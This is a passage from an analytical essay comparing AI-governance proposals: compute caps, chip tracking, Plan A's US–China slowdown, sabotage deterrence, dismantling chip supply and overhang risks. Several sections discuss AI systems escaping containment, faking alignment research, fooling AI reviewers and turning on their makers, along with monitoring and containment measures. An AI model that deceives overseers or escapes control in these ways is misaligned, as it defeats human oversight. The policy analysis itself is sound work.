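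Nobody could keep more than 16 H100 chips, or their equivalent, outside a monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Each performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second at best. At 40% of that speed, sixteen would need about five years to reach the 10²⁴ limit but only 18 days to reach 10²². The owner of a small, legal cluster could therefore break the approval rule unnoticed within weeks, but would need years to train anything the agreement forbids outright.

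Inspectors at monitored sites would at first have physical access to the chips and check whether the chips were running existing models or training new ones. Meanwhile, engineers would develop tamper-resistant controls built into the chips, which would allow more uses with fewer inspections.

The draft also bans research that makes general AI more capable. Better algorithms have historically cut the computation needed for a given level of ability about threefold each year. If that continued, the computation needed after *t* years would be

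*C(t) = C₀ / 3^t*

After three years, developers would need only a twenty-seventh of the computing power they needed at the start. A sixteen-chip limit would then have to fall below one chip to give the same protection. Some discoveries reduce the need more abruptly than this average. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, reduced it by an estimated factor of 7.2 by itself. Scher and colleagues conclude that if governments limited only chips, home computers would eventually become dangerous. They doubt that anyone could monitor home computers and think it would be wrong to try.

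To enforce the research ban, governments would rely on intelligence agencies, interviews with researchers and whistleblower programmes. Scher and colleagues consider this manageable because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. That argument is weaker than it was in 2025, because the best AI model now chooses experiments more efficiently than human experts on the tasks in *TasteVal*, and the draft would leave existing models in use. By the draft's own reasoning, once AI can do a substantial part of AI research, governments have to control how people use models as well as how they train them.

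The coalition would first restrict exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to countries that did not join. If a country pursued superintelligence anyway, members could impose sanctions and eventually disrupt the project by other means. A year ago, Scher and colleagues believed the agreement would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it immediately, but they warned that advances in AI could make it less effective.

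### Plan A

*AI 2040* would let AI development continue at a controlled pace. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030, and a deal between the US and China delays it to 2040. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, by a writer who contributed to the scenario, explains the sequence:

1. In the late 2020s, the two governments take joint control of the supply of new chips and trace the existing ones.
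2. They move the chips to licensed data centres, where each side's auditors can see what the other is doing. Engineers would need a year or two to get the monitoring equipment ready.
3. In the early 2030s, companies train stronger models under a ceiling on capability, which both countries raise at the same time.
4. In the mid-2030s, everyone pauses at AI about as able as the best human experts. Heavily guarded data centres contain these systems while they work on alignment.
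5. Around 2040, if people have become very certain that the systems are aligned, they give them the final say over dangers such as nuclear weapons. Superintelligence follows.

The pace is slow only compared with the alternative. Economic output in the scenario roughly doubles every year for part of the 2030s.

Companies would have to publish what happens in their research data centres, including how they train and align models, but customers' conversations would stay private. *Total research transparency would be nice* calls this rule the "beating heart" of the plan because it is the main way regulators would learn what to forbid. Competitors and foreign governments could read the logs as they appeared and would have good reason to point out anything dangerous. Companies would not publish the models themselves, so terrorists could not copy them and remove their safety training.

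Published research would also reach anyone cheating on the deal. Plan A would therefore get most progress from larger training runs and hold back new algorithms. Unlike a data centre, an algorithm can be copied by a cheat, and governments can't destroy it because people would remember it. Tom Davidson prefers the reverse, a ban on new data centres while algorithms continue to improve, because a huge stock of chips would make the race much faster if the deal collapsed. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that this was a very reasonable alternative.

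Plan A gives few details about how the governments would settle disagreements. In its example, a Chinese company makes progress in 2031 on AI that learns on the job. American regulators want to ban this and Chinese regulators don't, so the two presidents bargain and threaten each other until they agree. A critic objects in *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* that agreements exist to replace such confrontations with rules. The critic suspects the omission is deliberate, since a procedure that suited Washington would tend not to suit Beijing.

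One of the plan's authors replied that the team had debated how much structure to impose and would welcome something better. The author added that transparency and the power to destroy chips would improve on the present situation even without fixed rules. That may be right, but the critic also asked whether anyone would sign. A government would want to know how disputes would be resolved before making its economy vulnerable to them.

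The critic's other main worry is surveillance. If most of the economy runs on AI, whoever can read AI traffic can read nearly everything. Plan A allows up to 100,000 H100-equivalents worldwide for services that guarantee they keep no customer data, and another 100 million for services with a weaker, probabilistic guarantee. The AI Futures Project author answered that the plan would still work with much more private use, and that an unregulated race would concentrate power further. Scher and colleagues defend their own draft similarly, arguing that without it between one and ten people might control superintelligence. These replies compare the plans fairly with a race, but they don't show that a government would respect the privacy rules once it had the means to break them.

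### Deterrence by sabotage

Rival states might also hold each other back without an agreement. In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang described a form of deterrence they called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one state tries to dominate the world through AI, its rivals sabotage the project, by anything from a covert cyberattack to a missile strike on a data centre. Each state expects this and so has less reason to try. The three men argued that the leading AI powers were already in this position, because AI projects are relatively easy to damage.

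Sabotage requires little cooperation, but Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, point out that AI projects would have to be secure enough to keep out terrorists, yet open enough for rival governments to see their progress and interfere. Developers are fairly easy to watch when they train models on many thousands of chips, but this could become harder if training needed fewer. MIRI's *Summary* of the report adds that states might stop racing for dominance and still build advanced AI for economic reasons. Some of those systems could also escape control, and a rival might not think stopping them was worth a war.

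Plan A makes a similar threat part of a treaty. Chips in new data centres would stop working unless they kept receiving a code from the rival country. The two powers might also build data centres abroad, such as American ones in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada, so that either side could seize the other's chips without attacking its homeland. Only data centres built after the deal would be at risk, so if it broke down, both countries would be roughly where they started.

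Nuclear deterrence works partly because radar can show that missiles are in the air. The critic in *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* observes that nothing comparable would show that a training run was about to produce a superintelligence, and experts would disagree about whether it was. A government might also hesitate to destroy its rival's chips because it would lose its own chips and much of its economy too. Kokotajlo accepts that a country could defy the others, betting that they would not carry out the threat. He wants destruction to be so expensive that governments use it only to prevent something they fear more.

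Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, worries that easily destroyed data centres may tempt one side to strike first, or to strike during a false alarm. Both dangers are greater when deterrence is the only restraint. In Plan A, inspectors and published research would at least give governments better information before they had to decide whether to strike.

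### Four scenarios and the case for an off switch

Barnett and Scher treat mutual sabotage as one of four ways governments might respond to advanced AI. They rate each response for four dangers, including the world becoming stuck with a harmful regime or set of values.

| Scenario | What it needs | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Bad lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off switch and halt | Shared understanding of the danger; the means to monitor and restrict AI worldwide | Low | Low | Low | Mid |
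| US national project | A lasting American lead; tight security; aligned AI; no war and no seizure of power at home | High | Low | High | High |
| Light touch | Defences that keep up with misuse of widely available models | High | High | Mid | Mid |
| Threat of sabotage | A clear view of rivals' projects and the ability to damage them | Mid | Low | High | Mid |

In the second scenario, the US government races to build advanced AI and take control of its development worldwide. Even if it won, it would have to turn its lead into a decisive advantage, using AI systems it might not control. The third scenario resembles the world of early 2025, in which governments left most decisions to companies. Barnett and Scher know of no credible account of how this arrangement could stay stable, since they expect governments to step in as AI becomes more important to armies and economies.

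They favour an off switch for AI development, and expect governments will eventually need to use it. Governments could build the switch before they agreed that a halt was necessary. Someone who doubts that AI will ever escape human control might still want it as protection against terrorism or an arms race. The switch would take years to build, so governments that waited for a consensus might have no way to act on it.

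The ratings are the two researchers' own judgements, and they apply to each scenario once it exists. The low risks in the top row therefore apply only if governments have already overcome the political obstacles. Anyone choosing between the scenarios today also has to consider how likely governments are to do so. This is a stronger objection to relying on a full halt than to starting on the off switch, because a register of chips would be useful even without a halt.

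### Finding hidden chips

According to Koopmanschap and Barten, finding hidden chips is the first of the inspectors' three jobs to become impossible as the number of chips needed for a violation falls. Monitoring known chips would become more expensive but should still work, because inspectors can cut the power to a whole building if they can't tell what is happening inside. New chips remain traceable because few factories make them.

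Satellites can reliably identify data centres that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s. The limit in the MIRI draft is 16 H100s, which is more than 600 times smaller. That many chips fit in two servers, which could be kept in an ordinary office.

Sales records and other documents help more. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI, a research group, has publicly identified the buildings that hold about 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, although it looked only for large sites. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the chips, or 78%, to the companies that own them. Governments could also demand customer records and inspect buildings. According to Astral Codex Ten, Plan A estimates that governments with those powers could find 98.5% of existing chips.

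Smuggling is a reason to be cautious about that figure. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s into China by the end of 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's total computing power for AI. Smuggled chips could prevent a deal even if both governments were sincere. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that the Chinese government may not know where these chips are, and so may be unable to prove that it isn't hiding them. He thinks the United States should either enforce its export controls properly or repeal them.

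*Plan A* estimates how much AI computing power China could secretly obtain if it started diverting chips a year before the deal. The analysis, quoted in a discussion of *Additional research for Plan A*, gives an 80% chance that China would obtain between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's total without giving the US unambiguous evidence. The median estimate is 1.5 million H100-equivalents, before allowing for any later detection. This is a small share only because the world is expected to have more than 100 million by then. Such a project would need an enormous amount of electricity, and one version places it underneath a hydroelectric power station.

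The covert project would have about one-thirtieth of the computing power that the leading laboratories had before the deal. *Plan A* estimates that the project has about a 10% chance of building AI that outperforms top human experts before 2040 without being detected, and that the deal itself has about a 50% chance of dissolving or badly degrading by then. These figures come from a model rather than experience, and *Additional research for Plan A* acknowledges that team members had different intuitions about covert projects and remain very uncertain.

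### If dangerous AI needed little hardware

The estimate of 10% depends on the covert project staying short of computing power. If its algorithms improved threefold a year, the historical rate, it would make up a thirtyfold disadvantage in a little over three years (3^3.1 ≈ 30). Plan A is meant to slow algorithmic progress well below that rate. But people could still think about algorithms, and they would have to publish much of what they found.

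A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement expects researchers to discover an algorithm efficient enough to run a superhuman AI on modest hardware. The human brain is some evidence that this is possible. By one estimate, quoted in the discussion of *Additional research for Plan A*, a computer would need about 10¹⁵ operations a second to run a human brain, roughly what a single H100 can do. The commenter would like AI research shut down. Failing that, they would restrict advanced knowledge to people with security clearances and punish them for spreading it, as governments do with nuclear weapons.

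If American and Chinese officials both supervised the research, as the commenter proposed, both governments would learn about the algorithm. Another participant in the thread pointed out that each could then run it in secret. The commenter thought that keeping the algorithm from everyone else would still gain a little time.

Plan A replies that new designs which work far better with far less computing power have historically been rare. People have tried for decades to imitate the brain's way of learning without success, which suggests that it is hard. A participant in the same thread added that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on scale, so a small project would benefit little from it. These are good arguments about human researchers, but in 2026 AI systems solved several mathematical problems that had defeated people for decades, so a long record of human failure is weaker evidence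 of difficulty than it used to be.

Kokotajlo replies that if a hidden cluster could reach superintelligence in two years, the leading companies, with far more chips, could probably do it in a few months without restraints. Anyone who thinks AI is too easy to build for a treaty to work should therefore be more frightened of having no treaty. This is a sound reason to prefer a deal to a race, but it doesn't make the deal any safer, and it also supports the research ban that Plan A deliberately omits.

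### The record of the START treaties

MIRI's *Summary* cites the START treaties, which limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, as a precedent. They are a close precedent for inspections because two rivals who distrusted each other agreed to count large, expensive objects and let the other side's inspectors check. The first treaty was in force from 1994 to 2009. New START followed in 2011, limited each country to 1,550 deployed warheads, and allowed up to 18 on-site inspections a year. Both countries met the warhead limit by the 2018 deadline. Astral Codex Ten recounts that Russia suspended the treaty in 2023 because of tensions over Ukraine, and that it expired in 2026.

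Nuclear arms inspections can work for many years between hostile powers, but an unrelated dispute can end them. An AI agreement would be harder to verify, because better software cuts the computing power needed for a given AI capability to about a third each year, and nothing comparable reduces the metal needed for a missile. Cheating would also be more tempting, because a hidden superintelligence might change the balance of power, whereas a few hidden warheads would not have done so between two countries with more than a thousand each. Kokotajlo sees one difference that favours an AI agreement. He thinks a superintelligence built under present conditions would more likely than not turn on its makers, while nuclear weapons hardly ever threaten the country that owns them.

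### Washington at the end of 2026

Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the political will for their proposed agreement did not exist. Since then, the US government has shown that it can act quickly against a particular model. A June 2026 executive order called for a "voluntary framework" giving the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release, and disclaimed any licensing requirement. Yet on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which became available again on 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) calls the result a licensing system in practice.

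Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that he found this encouraging because an administration that had condemned licensing reversed itself so fast. The episode is better evidence that the administration can change policy quickly than that it is moving toward an agreement to limit AI development. The Commerce Department restricted finished models for less than three weeks and did not restrict training, which these agreements would have to control. In early November, the administration was also refusing to release information about its testing framework, The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026).

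President Trump gave mixed signals on AI regulation in November. Early in the month he said "I don't mind guardrails", provided that they did not leave the US far behind China, according to Reuters in *Trump says AI risks can be managed...* (2026). Taken literally, that condition favours rules that bind China too. But on 19 November he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", as Bloomberg reported in *Trump warns against robust regulations...* (2026). A halt with foreign inspectors in American data centres would be among the most robust forms of regulation, so he would presumably oppose it.

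Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins in the November midterm elections and take control in January 2027. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) argues that strong AI legislation has become much more likely, though it would still need Trump's signature. It also finds that AI did not seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures, so the result is not a mandate for a halt. Only the president can negotiate a treaty, and two-thirds of the Senate must then approve it. Congress could more easily pass measures that prepare for a deal, such as chip tracking, whistleblower protection and funding for verification equipment, all of which Kokotajlo recommends.

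He now thinks the US should regulate its own companies first and then ask China to do the same. One idea is to require AI companies to use 80% of their computing power to serve customers and only 20% for research and training. He tentatively guesses that this would slow progress by 25% to 50%. Much of China's progress comes from copying American work, so he expects China to slow down as well.

### Beijing's interests

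Kokotajlo doubts that China's leaders currently want a deal. He thinks they probably don't take loss of control very seriously and believe their position will improve with time. They might change their minds after more incidents of AI systems escaping control, or if they conclude that America's advantage in chips will keep them behind. Plan A would then offer them something close to a tie in a race they expect to lose.

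The critic in *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* is less sure that they will reach that conclusion. The critic puts the American lead in AI models at about eight months and notes that China is ahead in electricity generation, batteries, robots and many other areas. A rising, confident power may not accept a very intrusive agreement to avoid a defeat it doesn't foresee. The AI Futures Project author replied that the country falling behind generally has more reason to want a deal, so if China caught up, the US would become keener. But both governments need to want a deal at the same time, and whatever makes one keener may make the other less so. All of this is outsiders' reasoning about Chinese interests, not a position Beijing has stated.

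Plan A puts the chance that something like its proposal will happen at 5% to 20%. The team behind it has run about 100 war games in which people play governments and companies. In some, the US and China agreed to a global shutdown of AI, but usually after a superintelligence had gone rogue.

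## What a pause would be for, and how long it would have to last

The value of a pause in AI development depends on what people do during it, because a pause alone doesn't align any AI system. Supporters of each path would use the time differently.

| Use of the pause | Years needed | What people would have to show before ending it |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment research with human-level AI | About 10, or more if alignment proves harder | That the AI is aligned, and later that the method also works for superintelligence |
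| A mathematical theory of agents | Unknown | That the theory supports a trustworthy design and has survived increasingly ambitious tests |
| A first generation of enhanced people | About 30 to 40, plus time for their research | That these people have good aims and sound reasons for going on |
| Enhancement of most of the population | At least 40 | The same |
| Better relations between the great powers | Perhaps 100 | That rivals trust each other enough to restart slowly |

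The ten-year figure comes from Plan A, in which AI systems as capable as the best human experts help with the research. Astral Codex Ten describes billions of these systems putting tens of billions of researcher-years into alignment. In the best case, they would replace today's machine-learning systems with a more mathematical kind of AI and prove that it was aligned, or at least corrigible. Plan A could therefore produce something like the theory Kosoy wants, but it involves first building systems that Kosoy's procedure rules out until the theory is ready.

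Theorists working without such systems would presumably need longer. In 2023, Kosoy wrote only that there was "a long way to go" before the mathematics could support a design.

The first children born through germline engineering might turn 18 between about 2055 and 2065. In the AI Futures Project discussion of Plan A, one participant wanted to go far beyond a small group of such children and raise the whole world's average IQ by 3 SD, or 45 points. Kokotajlo answered that this would take at least about 40 years even if everything moved extremely quickly. Most parents would regard the technology as strange until the first children had grown up, and he thought it very unlikely to spread that far even after 60 years.

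The two also disagreed about how much enhancement matters. The participant considered it the main reason to want a long pause, and compared building superintelligence now to making an irreversible decision while drunk. Kokotajlo saw it as one of several ways the world could become better prepared, along with reliable lie detectors, monitoring that protects privacy, and a public that expects developers to prove their systems safe. These other changes might arrive sooner than an enhanced generation, but they would mostly help people enforce good decisions and wouldn't supply the ideas that Benson-Tilsen thinks are missing.

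The last row of the table comes from a participant in the same discussion who expects the world to improve by default. This participant would feel much better about slowly restarting AI development if the US and China became as friendly as France and Germany are now.

Most of these uses of a pause could be combined. Theorists could work while enhanced children grew up, and the children could later check the theory for mistakes. Research with human-level AI is the exception, because developers would first have to build AI more capable than today's, which a full halt would forbid. The pause would have to last as long as the slowest project people were relying on.

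### Conditions for ending a pause

Under Plan A, people would lift the restrictions in stages. Astral Codex Ten describes what they would have to establish at each one:

1. **Before running AI as able as the best human experts**, that it can't escape even if it tries. Data connections would be so slow that copying a model out would take decades, and guards would search visitors for storage devices. AI systems from other companies and countries would watch for suspicious behaviour. Researchers would also build some deliberately misaligned AI systems and measure how well they could hack or manipulate people.
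2. **Before relying on its alignment research**, that it does the work honestly instead of faking it.
3. **Before giving it the final say over dangers such as nuclear weapons**, that it is fully aligned. Humans would still decide ordinary policy.
4. **Before building superintelligence**, that the alignment method will work for a system far more capable than any that people have tested. If the aligned AI systems said that this would take until 2100, people should wait until 2100.

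The second stage looks hardest to judge, since AI-written reports have already fooled AI reviewers. The fourth stage has a more demanding standard, but by then people would have help from aligned AI in meeting it.

The dates in the scenario are flexible. One of the plan's authors said in the AI Futures Project discussion that if guards couldn't contain expert-level AI, people would have to pause at a lower level of capability. If alignment took longer than the couple of years expected at that stage, the plan would take longer too. A sceptic in the discussion doubted that people would still have any choice about handing over power after ten years alongside millions of human-level AI systems.

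The agreement that Scher and colleagues drafted at MIRI has a simpler condition, which is that it lasts until developers can build superintelligence safely. Somebody would still have to decide when they can, and a government eager to restart development would have a reason to accept weak evidence. Plan A has the same problem because it lacks a clear procedure for settling disagreements.

### Postponing transformative AI indefinitely

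Kosoy calls a pause with no planned end the butlerian metastrategy. Its supporters would postpone transformative AI indefinitely, so they would need an AI defence system that works without help from such AI. The defence would have to prevent anyone from building unaligned AI, because nobody would have an aligned one strong enough to fight it. *AI Alignment Metastrategy* raises two difficulties.

The first is that such a defence would be extremely hard to create, probably much harder than solving the technical problem of alignment. It would also get harder to maintain. Suppose a research ban slowed the improvement in algorithms from threefold a year to 10% a year (an invented figure). The sixteen chips that the MIRI draft lets people keep unmonitored would do as much after ten years as about 40 such chips do today, rising to about 1,900 after fifty years and 220,000 after a century. An exemption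 that hardly matters during a ten-year pause could therefore defeat a permanent one, unless governments kept lowering the limit or stopped progress almost completely.

In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Anthony Aguirre takes encouragement from the limits governments have already set on weapons of mass destruction and human bioengineering. Aguirre is a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns about the risks of powerful technologies. His examples show that a prohibition can last for decades. But few of the forbidden technologies would have made as much money as AI, and the countries that already had nuclear weapons mostly kept them.

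Whether a lasting defence is harder than alignment depends on how hard alignment is. Kosoy has a research plan for alignment and is fairly optimistic about it. Yudkowsky and Soares think alignment is beyond humans at their present ability, so for them a defence that could hold for several generations may be easier.

Kosoy's second difficulty is that even complete success would mean giving up enormous value. Never building transformative AI would forfeit its benefits, whereas after a forty-year delay people would still get them, although many would have died of diseases it might have cured sooner. Carlsmith's substitutes, such as narrow AI and enhanced humans, could recover some of the benefits. But a large enough collection of narrow systems might count as transformative AI, so a strict butlerian would have to forbid some of the substitutes too.

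### Keeping AI tools and forbidding autonomous general systems

Aguirre's proposal avoids this problem by banning AI systems based on their properties, not on how much they change the world. It defines artificial general intelligence as the combination of autonomy, generality and intelligence. Governments would forbid systems that combine all three at or above the level of the most capable humans. Developers could still build powerful "Tool AI" that lacks at least one of them. For example, a program that designs proteins better than any chemist is intelligent but narrow, and a general assistant that needs a person to direct every step isn't autonomous.

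Governments would enforce this mainly by limiting the computing power that developers could use to train and run AI. Developers would also be strictly liable for systems with all three properties, so they would have to pay for any harm those systems did even if they had been careful. More limited systems would be exempt from strict liability. Riskier systems would have to meet higher safety standards before anyone could develop or release them.

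The line has become harder to maintain since Aguirre proposed it. In March 2025 he wrote that autonomy lagged behind the other two properties, but the strongest public models are now general-purpose agents. Governments would probably have to restrict products that people already use, which is politically harder than forbidding future ones. People can also turn a tool into an agent, as they could with Bengio's Scientist AI. A limit on computing power wouldn't stop them if the tool was already legal, so much would depend on the liability rules.

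Aguirre also differs from the other supporters of a pause on what should end it. He argues that many dangers would remain even if developers solved alignment, because a few companies could still gain enormous power and rival states could still go to war over the technology. He would allow "more sovereign systems" only if people understood them, had institutions able to govern them, and deliberately chose, as humanity as a whole, to build them. His ban could therefore be lifted in principle, but the conditions for lifting it are more demanding than Plan A's.

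### Plan A against Plan S

When Plan A appeared in July 2026, Axios' *First look* (2026) summed up its advice as "slow everything down". Plan A includes a full shutdown, Plan S, as an alternative but recommends against it. According to Mowshowitz, its objections are that a shutdown would be unstable and that governments would be hard to persuade.

According to the argument about instability, any agreement to restrain AI will probably break down eventually, and after a shutdown breaks down, the race resumes more or less where it stopped. The value of an agreement therefore depends on how much useful work people finish before it breaks down, and they would finish more with expert-level AI than without it.

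Plan A puts the chance that its own deal will dissolve or badly degrade by 2040 at about 50%. This is a judgement, and the precedents vary widely. The START treaties limited nuclear weapons for decades, whereas the nuclear agreement with Iran lasted barely two years, as Astral Codex Ten notes.

A deal with a 50% chance of surviving each decade would have a 25% chance of lasting twenty years, 12.5% of lasting thirty and about 6% of lasting forty. The real risk of collapse might fall as governments got used to the arrangement, and a shutdown is a different deal from Plan A. But anyone who accepts figures like these has a strong reason not to rely on a plan that needs forty years.

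In a statement that Mowshowitz quotes, Soares calls Plan A the best concrete vision of a positive future he has seen but doubts that it would work as written. He expects people who work with AI on alignment to "converge on wrong answers". He thinks the honest answer would probably be that nobody can safely reach superintelligence with anything like modern methods. He also thinks people would be unlikely to listen, because they would prefer an answer that let them continue.

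Even so, he thinks attempting Plan A "doesn't look completely fatal". It might produce evidence that convinces world leaders to switch to Plan S, which he believes "has a shot". The leaders would have to be unusually competent and lucky, and heed the warning signs in time.

So the two sides agree that governments could start with Plan A, but they disagree about what the research would find and whether people could recognise a wrong answer. People already struggle to check AI research that no computer can score, which gives Soares's worry some support. That doesn't show that the answers would be wrong, and a ten-year slowdown would give researchers far more time to find mistakes than they have now.

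Switching to Plan S would do more economic damage the longer Plan A went on. By the mid-2030s, AI would do most of the work in the economy, so a shutdown would take away most people's income as well as end a research programme. Soares's hope is therefore more realistic if the warning signs appear early.

Plan A also depends on regulators being able to judge new algorithms, and one participant in the AI Futures Project discussion thinks they would fail. The participant imagines an Indian company that makes its AI subtly more capable and publishes a paper too vague for anyone to reproduce the method. The American regulator's 200 staff are also dealing with complaints that a European AI is biased against minorities and that a data centre in the ocean is harming fish. By the time they raise the matter, other companies have copied the technique. The participant doubts that such a system could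 slow algorithmic progress by more than half, and would rather have governments control physical objects.

Kokotajlo is less opposed to a shutdown than the recommendation suggests. He told another participant that Plan S was a serious proposal and "might even be better than Plan A".

### Restricting or dismantling chip production

Some people would make a collapse less dangerous by leaving the world with fewer chips. In the AI Futures Project discussion, a staff member at Lightcone, the organisation that runs the forum LessWrong, suggested a variant called Plan A\*. Under it, governments would heavily restrict the supply of chips but let research on algorithms continue. Progress would slow because researchers need chips for their experiments. The staff member thought this alone would often gain 15 to 30 years.

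That is a personal estimate, and it can be right only if a shortage of chips greatly slows research. If algorithms kept improving threefold each year, fifteen years of progress would have the same effect as multiplying the number of chips by about 14 million.

A more drastic proposal, *Systematically dismantle the AI compute supply chain*, recommends removing both the advanced chips and the factories that make them. Governments would buy out the companies and pay generously for any chips handed in. They might have to monitor former employees of the industry, but they wouldn't need mass surveillance. Consumers would lose little except AI, because phones and laptops have improved only modestly in recent years. The proposal becomes less effective with each year of delay, as more countries learn to make advanced chips and more chips come into use.

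A participant in the AI Futures Project discussion would also destroy the lithography machines and disperse the teams that build them. The participant estimates that rebuilding the industry and training leading AI models again would then take 10 to 20 years, which governments could use to revive the agreement. If this is right, the defence could last even if treaties sometimes failed, as long as each gap between treaties was shorter than the time it takes to rebuild.

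China's experience suggests that the estimate is plausible. China has been trying to build its own machine for the most advanced lithography since about 2019, with help from former ASML engineers. It reportedly finished a prototype in 2025 and aims to produce working chips with it by 2028. If it meets that target, the effort will have taken about nine years, even though China could buy parts from an existing supply chain. But people rebuilding an industry would have the advantage of knowing that their designs had worked before.

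Kokotajlo replied that dismantling the supply chain might be as good as Plan A or better, but that it would make covert projects more dangerous. A hidden cluster of 100,000 chips would give a covert project little advantage under Plan A, where the legal data centres contain more than 100 million. If almost all the other chips were gone, the same project could be the most powerful AI project in the world. He imagines a scenario in 2040 in which talks about a safe restart are making no progress and the covert project has made its algorithms ten to a hundred times better since 2030. In that scenario, the project will be able to automate AI research entirely within a few years.

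The participant answered that governments that had just destroyed their own chip factories would be visibly afraid of AI, so they would be unlikely to start such a project and quite likely to bomb one they discovered. The participant put the chance that spies would discover it at over 70%. AI chips may also wear out after about five years, and the project couldn't buy new ones. Even if the project built a superintelligence, the AI would have to build up an industry before it could defeat anyone, and other countries would probably notice. In Plan A, by contrast, the AI could take over robots and data centres that already existed.

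Another participant pointed out that fear doesn't remove the temptation to cheat. A country that considers AI very dangerous will want a stricter limit, but it can still gain power over its rivals by slightly exceeding the agreed limit. Kokotajlo thinks the comparison could go either way, which seems right because dismantling makes cheating rarer and slower but gives a successful cheat a larger advantage.

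Dismantling would also cost more. The same participant guessed that announcing Plan A would cause a stock market crash 30% to 50% as large as announcing full dismantling would. If so, Plan A would be easier to agree on, but industry would still oppose it fiercely.

### Overhang

An overhang is a stock of chips or ideas that builds up during a pause and that people could suddenly use when the pause ends. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* compares an overhang to dry wood piling up inside a city while people hold back a fire at the gates.

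Plan A slows algorithms but lets computing power grow about a hundredfold from 2030 to 2033, and another hundredfold by 2040. Its authors estimate that ten times as much computing power makes an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves its own successors, about five times as fast. If computing power has grown by a factor *g*, the explosion is therefore faster by a factor of

*5^(log₁₀ g)*

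If a deal collapsed in 2033, the intelligence explosion would be 25 times as fast, so one that would have taken a year would take about two weeks. If the deal collapsed in 2040, the explosion would be about 600 times as fast and would take less than a day.

Unused algorithms also accumulate under Plan A. Companies have to publish their new algorithms, including those that regulators then forbid them to use, so a country that left the deal could adopt all the forbidden ones at once.

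This would make the pause less stable, because a government that feared a rival might suddenly start an intelligence explosion would be tempted to start one first. How much it would add to the danger depends on what would have happened otherwise. If an intelligence explosion in 2030 were almost certain to kill everyone, making it faster could hardly make things worse. But if a shortage of computing power would have prevented the explosion, and the risk of extinction was only 10%, the stockpile could make the world much less safe.

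Under Plan A, each side could destroy the other's new chips if the deal broke down. Forethought doubts that this would work. If an intelligence explosion lasted only days, a government that needed several days to detect a violation and agree on a response would be too late. The violator could also copy its models and algorithms to a safe place before an attack. To prevent a quick recovery, the other side would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, which would mean destroying most of the physical economy.

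China would have a further reason to hold back. In 2040 it would have a little over half as much computing power as the US. If both sides destroyed everything built under the deal, only the older chips in storage would remain, and China would have just a tenth as much. One suggested remedy is to let highly reliable AI systems bomb the data centres without human approval. That would make the threat more credible, but a false alarm could then destroy much of the world economy before anyone had checked it.

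The reviewer in *Plan A by AI 2040* questions whether speed is a major cause of risk, and expects people's knowledge of how to align AI to matter too. A decade of research would leave people better prepared, but they would still need time to apply what they had learned, and an intelligence explosion that was over within a day would give them almost none.

A shutdown can also create an overhang of computing power. One participant in the AI Futures Project discussion noted that Plan S, as written, would let companies keep building chip factories and designing better chips. If the shutdown collapsed after several decades of this, the outcome could be worse than if there had been no pause. The participant would ban research on more efficient chips and shrink the existing stock, so that any later intelligence explosion would have to be slow.

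Forethought recommends limiting hardware first for a similar reason, and letting capability grow slowly through better algorithms. Developers would lose some safety, because large models that reason in readable language are easier to monitor than small models that reason in a form people can't follow. New algorithms would also be more likely than new hardware to reach covert projects. But if the approach turned out badly, governments could still build more data centres, whereas it would be much harder to persuade them to demolish ones their economies had come to depend on.

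*Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by one of the plan's authors, warns that a badly run pause could use up the political will for a better one, waste a careful developer's lead and leave more chips in the world. The author still thinks a simple slowdown is probably better than none, but expects the gain from managing a slowdown well to be larger than the gain from having a simple one at all.

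## How to compare the paths

Two people can agree on every fact about a path and still rank it differently, because one worries most about how long it takes and the other about what happens if it breaks down. Six criteria cover most of what they argue about:

1. **Difficulty**: how hard alignment can be before the path stops working.
2. **Years**: how long people must wait before the path protects them.
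3. **Coordination**: how many rivals have to agree, and for how long.
4. **AI help**: how far the path relies on work by AI systems.
5. **Failure halfway**: what state the world is in if people start down the path and it breaks down.
6. **Benefits forgone**: what good advanced AI would have done in the meantime.

| Path | Difficulty it can cope with | Years | Coordination | AI help | Failure halfway | Benefits forgone |
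|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incremental | Low to moderate | A few | Little to start, much more to end well | Very high | Possible AI takeover; leaked capabilities | Few |
| Theory-first | High, if mathematics can capture human values | Unknown | High, until the theory is ready | Low as first proposed, now growing | The theorems survive but protect nobody yet | Those of the waiting time |
| Enhancement | High, if abler people can solve the problem | 30 to 40, plus research | High, for decades | Low | Abler people may join AI companies | Decades' worth, partly replaced by abler humans |
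| Slowdown (Plan A) | Moderate to high | About 10 | Very high | Very high | A faster race with far more chips | Some, for about a decade |
| Permanent ban | Any | No end | Very high, for ever | None | The race resumes with alignment unsolved | Nearly all those of transformative AI |

This table compares paths to AI alignment, and its entries are rough judgements based on the evidence about each path. Wei Dai's table instead compared the kinds of AI people might end up with.

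The columns are better for spotting shared weaknesses than for adding up into a ranking, because one bad rating, such as arriving too late, can be enough to make a path fail. The incremental path and the slowdown both have AI do much of the alignment research, so both are at risk if people can't tell honest research from sabotage. The other three need rivals to hold back for a long or unknown time.

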